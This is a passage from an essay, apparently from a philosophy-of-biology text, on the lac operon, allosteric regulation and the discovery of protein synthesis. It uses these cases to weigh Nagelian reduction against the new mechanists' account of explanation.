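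3. When an inducer is present, it binds to the repressor, which can then no longer bind to the operator.
4. The cell copies the three genes together and makes all three proteins.

An operon consists of an operator and the neighbouring genes it controls. In his Nobel lecture, *Genetics of the bacterial cell*, Jacob (1965) compares the arrangement to a house with two doors, each with its own radio receiver, and two transmitters whose signal keeps both doors shut. If one transmitter breaks, the other still keeps both doors shut, but if one receiver breaks, its own door opens while the other stays closed. In a cell with two copies of the lac genes, one broken i gene should make no difference, while one broken operator should release only the genes on its own piece of DNA.

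Jacob, Perrin and colleagues (1960) had already tested this prediction in *L'opéron*. They used partial diploids, bacteria with a second copy of the lac region on a small extra piece of DNA. To find operator mutants, they looked for constitutive cells among diploids with two i<sup>+</sup> genes, because a mutation in one i gene would have had no visible effect there. The mutants they found, which they called o<sup>c</sup>, behaved like broken receivers.

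The table shows whether cells of each type make large amounts of working β-galactosidase. A slash separates the two copies in a partial diploid, and z<sup>−</sup> stands for a gene that cannot produce a working enzyme.

| Type | Genotype | Without inducer | With inducer | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | i<sup>+</sup> o<sup>+</sup> z<sup>+</sup> | No | Yes | The repressor blocks the operator until the inducer binds to it |
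| i-minus | i<sup>−</sup> o<sup>+</sup> z<sup>+</sup> | Yes | Yes | The cell has no working repressor |
| Partial diploid, i-minus | i<sup>+</sup> o<sup>+</sup> z<sup>−</sup> / i<sup>−</sup> o<sup>+</sup> z<sup>+</sup> | No | Yes | Repressor from the i<sup>+</sup> gene also reaches the operator on the other piece of DNA |
| Operator-constitutive | i<sup>+</sup> o<sup>c</sup> z<sup>+</sup> | Yes | Yes | The repressor cannot bind to the altered operator |
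| Partial diploid, o<sup>c</sup> beside z<sup>+</sup> | i<sup>+</sup> o<sup>+</sup> z<sup>−</sup> / i<sup>+</sup> o<sup>c</sup> z<sup>+</sup> | Yes | Yes | The altered operator controls the working z gene |
| Partial diploid, o<sup>c</sup> beside z<sup>−</sup> | i<sup>+</sup> o<sup>+</sup> z<sup>+</sup> / i<sup>+</sup> o<sup>c</sup> z<sup>−</sup> | No | Yes | The altered operator controls only the broken z gene |
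| Super-repressed | i<sup>s</sup> o<sup>+</sup> z<sup>+</sup> | No | No | The repressor binds to the operator but no longer responds to the inducer |
| Partial diploid, super-repressed | i<sup>s</sup> o<sup>+</sup> z<sup>+</sup> / i<sup>+</sup> o<sup>+</sup> z<sup>+</sup> | No | No | The altered repressor blocks both operators |

Monod reasoned that the super-repressed type should exist. If the repressor binds both the inducer and the operator, some mutations should stop it from binding the inducer but not the operator. Such a mutation should be dominant, and he and his colleagues isolated two mutants with these properties.

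The i gene thus has one mutant allele that is recessive to the normal one and another that is dominant over it. The theory explains both, which the chromosome theory could not have done. Jacob and Monod deduced the rows of the table from a hypothetical mechanism, not from biochemical laws. In 1961 no one had isolated a repressor, and everything they knew about it came from the effects of mutations. This counts against a reductionist reading of the explanation as a derivation of genetic regularities from biochemistry.

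They could also predict the effect of rearranging the parts. In 1965 Jacob reported on bacteria that had lost a stretch of DNA containing the lac operator and i gene. The loss had joined the end of the lac operon to the start of an operon for making purines, which are components of DNA. The cells still made permease and transacetylase, but galactosides no longer affected how much they made, and purines now shut production down. The operator next to a gene therefore determines which substances the gene responds to.

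### What the crosses left open

Jacob thought genetic analysis "can do no more than indicate the existence of regulatory circuits". Mutants showed that the cell contained something that acted like a repressor, but not what it was made of. In 1961 Jacob and Monod left open whether it was RNA or protein. RNA was attractive because it could recognize the operator by pairing with its DNA. Monod came to favour protein because probably only a protein could fit closely around a molecule as small as the inducer.

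Darden and Maull use this question to show that genetics needed biochemistry. They are right about the studies behind the 1961 proposal, but geneticists got further than their account suggests. A "nonsense" mutation in a gene makes the cell stop partway through building the gene's protein, and certain suppressor mutations elsewhere allow the cell to finish. If a suppressor repairs the effect of a mutation in the i gene, that gene's product must be a protein. Suzanne Bourgeois, Melvin Cohn and Leslie Orgel found such i mutants in 1965, a year before anyone isolated the repressor, and Monod called their evidence indirect but decisive. Beyreuther, in *Chemical Structure and Functional Organization of lac Repressor from Escherichia coli*, calls it convincing genetic evidence but reserves "final proof" for the isolation. Even so, the geneticists could interpret their mutants only because they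 knew how cells build proteins, which they had not learned from crosses alone.

Crosses were less useful for learning how the repressor interacts with other molecules. *Superrepressors of the lac Operon* describes a larger family of super-repressed mutants, most of which still responded to some inducers at higher concentrations than normal cells need. This suggests that their repressors bind the inducer weakly, but studies of living cells could not rule out that they bind the operator more tightly, or that they bind the inducer without releasing the operator.

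Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill isolated the repressor at Harvard in 1966. Cells contain very little of it, and nobody could recognize it in a test tube by its ability to repress, so Gilbert and Müller-Hill looked for a protein that binds IPTG, a synthetic inducer that β-galactosidase does not break down. They put a cell extract in a bag whose walls let small molecules through but hold proteins back, and placed the bag in a solution of radioactive IPTG. If a protein in the bag binds IPTG, more radioactivity collects inside than outside. With this test, they could purify the extract step by step, each time keeping the portion that bound IPTG.

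The operon theory had predicted this property, but binding a galactoside is not enough to identify a repressor, because the permease also binds galactosides. Monod's group had discovered the permease earlier, when they used radioactive inducers to try to learn how inducers act. Further evidence came from i mutants, in which Darden and Maull report that the protein was missing or defective, as the theory required. Gilbert and Müller-Hill then mixed the protein with DNA and spun the mixture in a centrifuge. According to Beyreuther, the protein travelled with DNA that contained the lac operator, but only if there was no IPTG. This reproduced the second and third steps of the operon theory outside the cell.

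Later chemical work also partly corrected a guess by the geneticist Jacob. He had thought it most plausible that the repressor acts directly on DNA and that the cell does not copy the operator into messenger RNA, though he added that chemists would have to settle the question. He was right that the repressor acts on DNA, but the cell does copy the operator. Macmillan reports that when biochemists determined the order of the bases, the units of DNA and RNA, they found that the first 21 bases of the messenger match the operator.

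### Allosteric regulation

No one had isolated the repressor until 1966, and this was one reason to think about how such a molecule could work. The inducer was puzzling because it bound quickly and reversibly, came away chemically unchanged, and took no part in the reactions it set off. Monod, Jacob and Jean-Pierre Changeux looked for a model among enzymes whose activity depends on a small molecule that is neither their raw material nor their product. One of these, from rabbit muscle, becomes active when a particular nucleotide binds to it, although the nucleotide takes no part in the reaction.

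They concluded that such proteins have two separate binding sites. The active site binds whatever the protein acts on, and the allosteric site binds a regulating molecule. When the regulating molecule is bound, the protein has a different shape, or conformation, which alters what the active site can do. They called this change of shape an allosteric transition. In the repressor, the active site binds the operator and the allosteric site binds the inducer.

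Since the two sites are separate, the two ligands need not be chemically similar. The structure of the protein, which depends on its gene, connects them. Monod thought this freedom had allowed evolution to connect chemical pathways in whatever way was useful to the organism. He also saw that the idea was too accommodating, since a few allosteric transitions could explain almost any process on paper. Boris Magasanik, a fellow biochemist, told him it was the most decadent theory in biology.

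In 1965 Monod, Changeux and Jeffries Wyman proposed a more specific theory. Morange points out in *A new life for allostery* that biologists have used "allostery" since the 1960s both for changes of shape in general and for this theory in particular. Changeux had studied one bacterial enzyme, John Gerhart and Pardee had studied another, and both enzymes behaved in the same odd way. Most enzymes take up a ligand rapidly at first and then level off as their sites fill. These two took up little at low concentrations, much more over a narrow range, and then levelled off, which gives an S-shaped curve. Haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, had long been known for such a curve. According to Darden and Maull, Monod and his colleagues saw that the repressor's pattern of activity was S-shaped too.

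The 1965 theory has four main postulates. An allosteric protein consists of several identical subunits. They are arranged symmetrically, so none occupies a special position. The protein has at least two conformations. When it changes from one to another, it tends to keep its symmetry, which means the subunits change together.

### From the parts to the curve

The equation is simplest if we assume that the ligand binds to only one of two conformations. It uses four quantities:

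- n is the number of subunits, each with one site for the ligand.
- L is the number of molecules in the non-binding conformation for every one in the binding conformation, when there is no ligand.
- a is the concentration of the ligand, in units of the concentration at which half the sites of the binding conformation would be full.
- Y is the saturation, the fraction of all sites that are full.

Suppose there are L molecules in the non-binding conformation for each empty molecule in the binding one. By the ordinary chemistry of reversible binding, each site in the binding conformation is full a times as often as it is empty. For a protein with two subunits, this gives 2a molecules with one site full and a<sup>2</sup> with both full for every empty one, and 1 + 2a + a<sup>2</sup> = (1 + a)<sup>2</sup>. With n subunits, the total is (1 + a)<sup>n</sup>. The share of all molecules in the binding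 conformation is therefore

(1 + a)<sup>n</sup> / [L + (1 + a)<sup>n</sup>].

In these molecules, a fraction a/(1 + a) of the sites is full. In the others none is. Multiplying the two fractions gives the saturation of the whole:

Y = a(1 + a)<sup>n−1</sup> / [L + (1 + a)<sup>n</sup>].

The table gives the results for n = 4 and L = 1000.

| a | Sites full if every molecule could bind, a/(1 + a) | Molecules in the binding conformation | Saturation, Y |
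|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

At a = 1 hardly any sites are full, because nearly all the molecules are in the conformation that cannot bind. Once a molecule binds a ligand, it cannot return to that conformation until the ligand leaves, so its three other sites stay available. Adding ligand therefore increases the number of sites where ligand can bind. Raising the saturation from 10 to 90 per cent takes 81 times as much ligand for an ordinary protein, but only about five times as much for this one. The effect depends on the subunits changing together. For n = 1 the equation becomes Y = a/(1 + L + a), which gives an ordinary saturation curve however large L is.

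The repressor cannot bind the operator when it is in the conformation that binds the inducer. With the same illustrative numbers, and ignoring the operator's own effect on the balance between conformations, 98 per cent of the repressor molecules could bind the operator at a = 1, 44 per cent at a = 5 and 6 per cent at a = 10. A mutation that weakens inducer binding tenfold has the same effect as cutting a from 10 to 1, so 98 per cent could still bind the operator and the cell would be super-repressed. A mutation that multiplies L by 100 would also cause strong repression, with 87 per cent able to bind the operator at a = 10. Raising the inducer concentration would restore the normal response in both cases, by a factor of ten in the first and about three and a half in the second. The equation therefore explains why studies of living mutants could not determine which change had taken place.

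### Is the derivation a reduction?

The derivation resembles Nagel's example of the gas law. Biochemists had measured the S-shaped curve without knowing what caused it. The premises describe the shapes and numbers of molecules and include a general law about reversible binding. A connecting statement identifies the measured saturation with the fraction of sites that are full, and the curve then follows by algebra. Monod reported that the model explained and predicted most of the behaviour, "sometimes very complex in appearance", of many allosteric proteins. By Nagel's standard, the derivation is at least a small reduction.

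The postulates about subunits and symmetry are assumptions about how certain proteins happen to be built, not laws of physical chemistry. But the derivation of the gas law also needs assumptions about molecules that are not laws. An opponent of reduction who rejects the protein case on this ground would have to reject Nagel's own example too.

One better reason for caution is that in 1965 nobody could calculate L from the chemistry of a protein. Researchers chose values that made the equation fit the measured curve, so the derivation explained why the curve was S-shaped but did not predict its exact form from the parts. Another is that a good fit did not prove the postulates. In a rival theory by Daniel Koshland, the subunits change shape one after another as each binds a ligand, which can also produce S-shaped curves. Researchers needed to look at the proteins themselves. *The lac repressor*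 (Lewis, 2005) reviews structures of the repressor alone, with its operator and with its inducer, which show the different conformations and the molecular basis of the switch between them.

The derivation also covers only one of the two bridges, the one from a protein's structure to its chemical activity. Getting from that activity to the genotypes in the first table also requires the facts that the operator lies beside the z gene, that the i gene's product can spread through the cell, and that the operator has no such product. These facts concern the arrangement of a particular bacterium and do not hold for gene control in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology*, biologists at first thought that removing repressors might be the usual way genes become active in developing embryos, and then found many other forms of control. The operon theory describes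 one type of mechanism, and there was no general law of gene control to derive.

Marcel Weber's *Philosophy of Experimental Biology* (2005) defends a form of reductionism that does not need such a law. Weber argues that explanations in experimental biology get their force from the laws of physics and chemistry, and that biologists contribute descriptions of the systems to which these laws apply. He calls this dependence on other sciences explanatory heteronomy. His main example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model of the nerve impulse, but the argument also fits the repressor well. The S-shaped curve follows from applying the law of reversible binding to a protein with four subunits and two shapes, and the description of the protein alone would not yield any curve.

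In a 2008 reply to Weber, Carl Craver, one of the new mechanists, pointed out that Hodgkin and Huxley could derive many features of the nerve impulse from their equations but insisted that they had not explained it, because they did not know how the nerve cell's membrane changes to let charged particles through. Craver holds that an explanation must describe the mechanism, and that applying physical laws to a phenomenon is not enough. Other mechanists go further and treat activities such as binding as basic, without analysing them in terms of laws.

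The lac system can be used to support Craver's side. The law of reversible binding is the same for every genotype in the table, so the missing repressor, not the law, explains why an i<sup>−</sup> cell makes enzyme without an inducer and a normal cell does not. In the bacteria with joined operons, permease production came to depend on purines because the genes were now joined to a different operon, while the laws of chemistry stayed the same. Weber could answer that physicists also need to know where a planet is before they can calculate its orbit, and nobody concludes from this that the law of gravitation doesn't explain orbits. That is a fair reply to anyone who claims that laws explain nothing. But in giving it, Weber would concede that the arrangement of the parts is part of the explanation, and biologists had to discover this arrangement by experiments on mutants because they could not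 have deduced it from chemistry. The two sides disagree less about what scientists can derive than about which premises matter most to the explanation. The steepness of the curve is hard to explain without the law, but the arrangement provides nearly all the information needed to explain the differences between genotypes.

The two theories of the repressor do not fit Darden and Maull's guess that causal links look more reductive than part-whole links. Both theories are causal, since one traces genetic effects to biochemical causes and the other, the allosteric theory, traces a protein's activity to changes in its structure. But the allosteric theory looks far more like a reduction, probably because it also relates parts to a whole, deriving a protein's behaviour from the number and behaviour of its subunits.

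Darden and Maull also cite Kenneth Schaffner, a philosopher who had himself developed a version of Nagel's model. In 1974 he called derivational reduction "peripheral" to the development of molecular biology. The operon theory was one of his cases, and he observed that Jacob and Monod had worked with biological and chemical entities together, not at a strictly chemical level. His account is accurate for 1959 to 1961, when the cross of i<sup>+</sup> and i<sup>−</sup> bacteria, the search for operator mutants and the first statement of the theory did not depend on a derivation from chemistry. It is less accurate for 1965, when Monod, Wyman and Changeux gained support for their theory by deriving the curves that biochemists had measured.

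## Protein synthesis: two fields working towards the middle

Jacob and Monod's operon theory explains what turns the production of a protein on or off, but not how a cell makes one. Biochemists and molecular biologists worked this out between about 1950 and 1967, starting from opposite ends of the process. Biochemists studied how cells join amino acids into proteins and where the energy comes from. Molecular biologists, then a small new group interested in the structure of DNA, asked how a gene determines the order of the amino acids. Neither group had a finished theory to derive from the other's. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) uses the episode to support a general account of what biologists look for when they explain something, and it became the best-known statement of the new mechanists' view.

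### Two incomplete schemes

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty kinds, and what the protein does depends on their order. Strong chemical bonds hold the chain together. In the 1940s, leading biochemists thought cells might form these bonds by running protein-digesting enzymes in reverse. Rheinberger's *A Brief History of Protein Biosynthesis and Ribosome Research* explains that this was hard to reconcile with measurements showing that the bonds take energy to form.

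Paul Zamecnik, a biochemist at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, approached the problem with his group by adding radioactive amino acids to slices of rat liver and measuring how much radioactivity ended up in the protein. A chemical that stops cells from making energy-rich phosphate compounds also stopped the amino acids from entering the protein. Philip Siekevitz, a member of the group, ground up liver cells and separated the mixture in a centrifuge. None of the fractions was active alone, but together they were as active as the unseparated mixture. By 1953 the group needed only two of the fractions, the microsomes (tiny particles rich in RNA) and a fluid containing enzymes. They also had to add ATP, the molecule that supplies energy for many reactions in the cell.

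Zamecnik's 1953 diagram sums up this work. It shows the cell producing ATP, activating the amino acids and joining them into protein at the microsomes. It includes no DNA or RNA, and no step that orders the amino acids. The method partly accounts for this gap, since the radioactivity in a protein shows how much of an amino acid it has taken up, but not where in the chain the amino acid is. Machamer and colleagues add that Zamecnik, in a 1999 letter, remembered knowing since 1944 that DNA must have some role, so the diagram shows what he had evidence for rather than everything he suspected.

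James Watson's scheme of February 1954 tried to explain how amino acids are put in order to make a protein. George Gamow, a physicist, had suggested that proteins form directly on DNA, in holes between the bases. The surrounding bases would give each hole its shape, and each shape would fit one amino acid. According to Fry (2022), in *Crick’s Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA*, Gamow counted twenty kinds of hole, which matched the number of amino acids. Watson knew of evidence that proteins form in association with RNA, so he moved the holes to RNA. Amino acids would drop into the holes in the right order, and neighbours would then bond. The scheme did not include a source of energy for the bonds.

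### What was wrong with the holes

Francis Crick, who had worked out the structure of DNA with Watson, criticized Gamow's version in early 1955 in a note to the RNA Tie Club, an informal group that Gamow had founded to work on the problem. Neighbouring holes in Gamow's model shared bases, so each amino acid would limit which ones could come next, but the few protein sequences then known did not seem to follow such limits. A cell could also read the holes in either direction, so it would make every protein backwards as often as forwards. An amino acid in a chain takes up the length of one base pair, while Gamow's holes needed two.

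Crick's main objection was that DNA and RNA have no surfaces that could distinguish similar amino acids. "Where are the knobby hydrophobic surfaces to distinguish valine from leucine and isoleucine?" he asked. DNA instead has a pattern of places where hydrogen bonds can form. These bonds are weak attractions between slightly charged parts of molecules, and they cause each base to bind to one particular partner.

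The evidence against Watson's version came in 1958, when Andrei Belozersky and Alexander Spirin reported that DNA varied a great deal in its bases between species, while RNA was very similar. Most RNA is in the ribosomes, the working particles within the microsomes. If ribosomes are much the same everywhere, they are unlikely to have the many different rows of holes that different proteins would need. Machamer and colleagues describe this as a comparison of base sequences and say that it disproved the scheme. Judging by its title, however, the 1958 paper compared compositions, meaning the proportions of the bases. Two RNA molecules with the same proportions can still have different sequences, so the result made the holes implausible but did not strictly rule them out.

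### Filling the gap

In the same note Crick proposed an alternative, in which a special enzyme would join each amino acid to a small "adaptor" molecule. The adaptor would form hydrogen bonds with matching bases on the template nucleic acid, so the amino acid itself would not need to fit the template. Watson replied by letter that he disliked adaptors, and nobody tried to test the idea.

Meanwhile the Boston biochemists found the adaptors without looking for them. In 1955 Mahlon Hoagland, a colleague of Zamecnik's, reported that enzymes activate amino acids in this reaction:

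amino acid + ATP → amino acid–AMP + pyrophosphate

AMP is what remains of ATP when it loses two of its three phosphates, which come off together as pyrophosphate. Late that year Zamecnik tested whether his cell extract could make RNA by adding radioactive ATP. In a parallel experiment he used the radioactive amino acid leucine instead, and, as Rheinberger recounts from his notebook, the leucine also became attached to RNA. The group then identified a second reaction:

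amino acid–AMP + transfer RNA → amino acid–transfer RNA + AMP

When they mixed this product with microsomes, most of the amino acid moved from the RNA into protein.

Watson told Hoagland about Crick's idea at the end of 1956, and Hoagland saw at once that it explained his results. Crick was slower to accept the match because he had expected an adaptor of about three bases, and Zamecnik's early measurements put transfer RNA at about sixty, which was itself an underestimate. Crick supposed that enzymes cut the molecule into smaller pieces, and the Boston group looked for such pieces until 1960 without finding any.

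Most biologists still believed that the RNA of the ribosomes was the template. The bacterial crosses in Paris suggested instead that there was a short-lived intermediate between a gene and its protein. Jacob, Sydney Brenner and Matthew Meselson tested this by growing bacteria on heavy isotopes, which made the ribosomes heavy. They then infected the bacteria with a virus and supplied radioactive material to label any new RNA. The new viral RNA attached to the old, heavy ribosomes. A ribosome can therefore use a template that arrives after the cell has built it, and this template is the messenger RNA.

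In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added an artificial RNA, with U as its only base, to a bacterial extract. The extract produced a chain containing only one kind of amino acid, phenylalanine. By 1967 biologists knew which amino acid goes with each group of three bases. The table compares the early schemes with the result.

| | Zamecnik, 1953 | Watson, 1954 | Late 1960s |
|---|---|---|---|
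| Energy for the bonds | ATP activates the amino acids | No source | ATP activates the amino acids |
| What orders the amino acids | No step | Holes of different shapes in RNA | Hydrogen bonds between transfer RNA and messenger RNA |
| Role of RNA | None | Template that holds the amino acids directly | Messenger RNA carries the order, transfer RNA carries the amino acids, and ribosomal RNA is part of the ribosome |
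| Where proteins form | Microsomes | RNA | Ribosomes, which can make any protein |

Zamecnik compared the two groups to teams building a railway across a continent from opposite ends, both knowing which way they had to go. The comparison describes the result more accurately than the work. Crick and Zamecnik both attended a conference in New Hampshire in June 1956, but Fry reports that Zamecnik left before Crick spoke about adaptors. Crick attended Zamecnik's lecture on RNA and protein synthesis, but did not learn of transfer RNA until the following January. Messenger RNA, the other missing part, came largely from a third group, the bacterial geneticists.

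### The definition and its parts

Machamer and colleagues define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from set-up conditions to termination conditions. In protein synthesis, the set-up includes a messenger RNA, a ribosome, amino acids and a source of energy, and the termination condition is a finished protein. Machamer and colleagues avoid the words "input" and "output" because much of the set-up does not go into the mechanism. For example, the shape of the ribosome and the acidity of the cell are there all along and affect what happens.

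Entities are the things that take part in a mechanism, such as transfer RNA, and activities are the things they do that produce change, such as bonding. Each depends on the other. Two bases can form hydrogen bonds only because they have the right shapes and charges, and bonding cannot happen without something that bonds. In *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, Kaiser concludes from this that an entity belongs to a mechanism only if it engages in some activity at least once while the mechanism runs. She also argues that an activity need not change the entity that engages in it, because some mechanisms depend on a part staying as it is for a while, as when a channel in a nerve cell has to remain open.

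Organization covers where the entities are, how they face one another, and the order, speed and duration of the activities. A ribosome, for example, has to hold two transfer RNAs so that their amino acids are close enough to bond. Regularity means the mechanism always or usually works the same way under the same conditions.

Productive continuity means that each stage gives rise to the next without a gap. In the diagram A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities, and a biologist who cannot name the activity behind an arrow has not yet explained that step. Zamecnik could not name the activity that would order the amino acids. His diagram was what Machamer and colleagues call a mechanism sketch, because it had a gap that nobody yet knew how to fill. A mechanism schema is also abstract, but biologists know how to fill in the details. "DNA → RNA → protein" became a schema once they could supply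 the enzymes, the types of RNA and the bonds for any particular protein.

A schema's degree of abstraction is different from how widely it applies. The schema is "RNA → protein" in some viruses and "RNA → DNA → RNA → protein" in retroviruses. Both are as abstract as the usual "DNA → RNA → protein" but hold for far fewer cases.

Watson's holes are harder to classify as a sketch or a schema. Machamer and colleagues treat them as a plausible schema that turned out to be false, since he had named both the entities and the activity. Stegmann (2016), in *'Genetic Coding' Reconsidered*, finds that when biologists of the 1950s wrote of a "code", they were referring to mechanism sketches of how nucleic acids could possibly order amino acids. Whether a description counts as a sketch or a schema thus seems to depend on how much detail one expects. A schema that looks complete can also be further from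 the truth than a sketch with an obvious gap. Zamecnik's scheme survived as part of the final account, while Watson's ordering step did not.

Every description of a mechanism stops somewhere. Machamer and colleagues call this bottoming out, and hold that the stopping point depends on the field. Molecular biologists stop at molecules and their bonds, and seldom ask how quantum mechanics explains a hydrogen bond. The activities at the bottom are of four kinds:

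- Geometrico-mechanical activities, such as fitting, turning and pushing.
- Electro-chemical activities, such as attracting, repelling and bonding.
- Energetic activities, such as the diffusion of a substance across a membrane.
- Electro-magnetic activities, such as the conduction of impulses by nerve cells.

In these terms, the final scheme replaced the geometrico-mechanical activity in Watson's scheme (fitting into a hole) with an electro-chemical one (hydrogen bonding). Historians of biology usually write about the discovery of entities such as transfer RNA, but Crick first settled on the activity and then asked what sort of entity could carry it out.

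Other mechanists define the term differently. In 1996, Stuart Glennan defined a mechanism as a complex system whose parts interact "according to direct causal laws". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes this definition as arguably the first. In 2002 he replaced the laws with generalizations that hold when conditions change. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen (2005) define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organization. Many mechanists now accept a minimal definition, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of entities whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for the phenomenon. This definition leaves out function. It also leaves out regularity, to allow for mechanisms that work only once or unreliably.

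Much of the new mechanists' picture of research comes from an earlier book, *Discovering Complexity* (1993), by Bechtel and Robert Richardson. It describes how researchers combine decomposition, which divides a system or what it does into components, with localization, which assigns a task to a particular component. Siekevitz, for example, separated liver cells into fractions with a centrifuge and located the incorporation of amino acids in the microsomes. But the microsomes did nothing without the other fractions, so he could assign them only part of the task.

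### Why activities are supposed to explain

Machamer and colleagues argue that regularities exist because entities act in certain ways, so the activities explain the regularities. They reject the older view that a scientist explains an event by deriving it from a law or regularity. Someone who breaks one regularity into several smaller ones, they argue, has described it at greater length but has not yet shown what produces it.

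The genetic code consists of 64 regularities, one for each possible group of three bases. Anyone who has the table can predict a protein from its messenger RNA without knowing about transfer RNA, but the table does not explain why UUU codes for phenylalanine. It does so because an enzyme attaches phenylalanine to a transfer RNA whose bases pair with UUU. If the enzyme attached a different amino acid, that amino acid would end up in the protein instead, even though the bases would pair in the same way.

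Machamer and colleagues also doubt that biologists have many laws. Ohm's law describes some of what happens in nerve cells, but no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA. Kenneth Schaffner argued that causal mechanisms depend on more basic "laws of working". They reply that activities already support claims about what would happen if, say, a single base were different, and that positing a law behind those activities adds nothing philosophically.

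This is the less convincing part of the argument, for the reason Weber could give about the lac repressor. Physicists describe the attraction between bases with laws, and biologists stop before they reach those laws only because their interests end there.

Machamer and colleagues also separate understanding from truth. They write that Gamow's holes made the ordering of amino acids intelligible by showing how it might arise, even though no such holes exist. What a field finds intelligible changes over time and may derive partly from our own experience of pushing, pulling and turning things. If so, an account in terms of activities can satisfy scientists even if it is false, so they need separate evidence to check it. For protein synthesis, that evidence came from Sanger's protein sequences, the composition of RNA and the experiment with heavy ribosomes.

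### The case against derivation

Machamer and colleagues give two arguments against describing such work as reduction in Nagel's sense. The first is that a reduction is a fixed relation between two theories, whereas biologists built their account of protein synthesis piece by piece and kept revising it. They gave up the proposed holes in DNA, kept the activation of amino acids and added two kinds of RNA that nobody had included at the start. In 1954 neither side had a completed theory that could serve as the premise or conclusion of a reduction.

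This history is accurate, but as with the chromosome theory, the order of discovery does not determine which laws follow from which. One can still ask whether the genetic code, as biologists knew it in 1967, follows from the chemistry of the enzymes and transfer RNAs.

The second argument concerns explanation. Machamer and colleagues repeat Schaffner's admission that derivation is peripheral, and add that biologists need more than one level to make a mechanism intelligible. Their main example is that one cannot properly understand a channel that lets sodium into a nerve cell without knowing the channel's role in sending signals. Similarly, a chemist could fully describe the hydrogen bonds between two pieces of RNA without realizing that these bonds put the amino acids of a protein in order.

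The chemist would miss why these bonds matter among the thousands of others in a cell. But knowing which bonds to look at is different from explaining what they do. Once biologists had picked out the bonds, they explained the order of the amino acids entirely by molecules and their activities. Whether this counts as reduction, in a sense weaker than Nagel's, is a separate dispute.

### Darden's strategies for discovery

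Darden and Maull did not explain how scientists find the right relation between two fields. Darden (2002) makes some progress on this in *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms*, which describes three ways to reason toward an unknown mechanism.

In schema instantiation, a researcher starts with an abstract pattern that has worked elsewhere, lists the roles in it and looks for entities and activities to fill them. Biochemists had such a pattern for reactions that need energy:

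reactants + energy + enzymes → energy-rich intermediate → product

For proteins, the reactants are amino acids, the energy comes from ATP and the intermediate is the amino acid joined to AMP. This pattern was useful but incomplete, because it had no role for RNA, which is neither a reactant nor a product. The final account also needed the pattern Watson had sketched in 1952, which went from DNA through RNA to protein, though nobody could then specify what the RNA did.

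Modular subassembly means putting together groups of components that researchers already know from other mechanisms. Darden's main example is reverse transcriptase, an enzyme discovered in 1970 that copies RNA back into DNA. It allowed biologists to propose mechanisms that had seemed impossible. In 1988 John Cairns and his colleagues suggested that bacteria might use it to write useful changes back into their genes, but later work showed that the enzyme was not involved. Darden and Craver (2002), in *Strategies in the interfield discovery of the mechanism of protein synthesis*, name only the other two strategies in that discovery. Still, Crick's adaptor fits modular subassembly fairly well, because he took base pairing from the structure of DNA and used it for a new purpose.

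Forward and backward chaining are for filling gaps one stage at a time. In forward chaining, researchers ask what the known entities are able to do next. Watson and Crick did this in 1953 when they saw that the two strands of DNA could separate and that each could then attract matching bases, which would produce two copies. In backward chaining they start from a later stage and ask what must have come before. The biochemists' reasoning went roughly as follows:

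1. The end product is a chain of amino acids with strong bonds between them.
2. Forming such bonds takes energy.
3. The stage just before must therefore contain amino acids in an energy-rich form.
4. Such a form should be possible to isolate, and Hoagland's experiments detected it.

The molecular biologists reasoned forward from DNA to an RNA copy with its bases in a corresponding order. According to Darden, the two groups met in the middle when they discovered the types of RNA and their roles.

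Darden calls these strategies "compiled hindsight". They are advice drawn from past cases, and she does not claim that the scientists followed them, that the list is complete or that any of them will help in a given case. Fry's history shows why this caution is necessary. He describes Hoagland and Zamecnik as working with "no guiding theory". That seems too strong for the activation of amino acids, since the biochemist Fritz Lipmann had speculated about it in the early 1940s and Hoagland had just spent a year in his laboratory. The description is right for transfer RNA, which was discovered in an experiment meant for something else. Darden herself says that reasoning back from the finished protein did not suggest an RNA intermediate.

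Crick's adaptor shows both the value and the limits of reasoning from activities. Crick correctly inferred the adaptor's role from hydrogen bonding, which requires only three bases. But he could not infer from hydrogen bonding what else the molecule might need. Zamecnik suggested that the enzymes could recognize the right adaptor only if it was larger than three bases. Because Crick was wrong about the molecule itself, he and the Boston group spent about three years pursuing three-base adaptors that did not exist.

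The strategies have also failed. Running digestive enzymes in reverse was an attempt to fill in a known pattern, and Gamow's holes were an attempt to reason forward from the shape of DNA. Judging how good the strategies are would require counting such failures along with the successes, which Darden does not attempt.

### Which details explain?

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that the mechanists' account permits far too much. She objects that its claims, though not false, amount to little more than the slogan that some explanations show how things work, and do not separate good explanations from bad ones.

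Her example is a nerve cell that releases signal molecules at one end when it receives them at the other. The textbook explanation is that the molecules open channels in the cell's membrane, charged particles rush in, and the change travels along the cell until it triggers the release. She then constructs three bad explanations that also describe organized parts and how they change:

- Suppose that the membrane vibrates slightly whenever the molecules arrive, with no further effect. One model cites the vibration as a step toward the release. This is a causation error.
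- Another divides the cell into four equal chunks, each of which changes the state of the next. This is a carving error, because the parts are arbitrary.
- The last follows every atom in the cell. This is a zooming error, because it gives the wrong amount of detail.

Mechanists can answer that the vibration is not an activity that produces the release. Franklin-Hall replies that they have no general account of what makes something an activity, and so leave scientists to decide what counts as one. If they borrow a theory of causation from elsewhere, as Craver does, then that theory, rather than their account of mechanisms, identifies the activities. Craver has also proposed tests for whether a part belongs to a mechanism, but Franklin-Hall argues that the four chunks pass them. Saying that the right parts are those a field accepts would be like defining a species as whatever taxonomists call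 a species. This objection applies directly to bottoming out, since Machamer and colleagues let each field decide where to stop.

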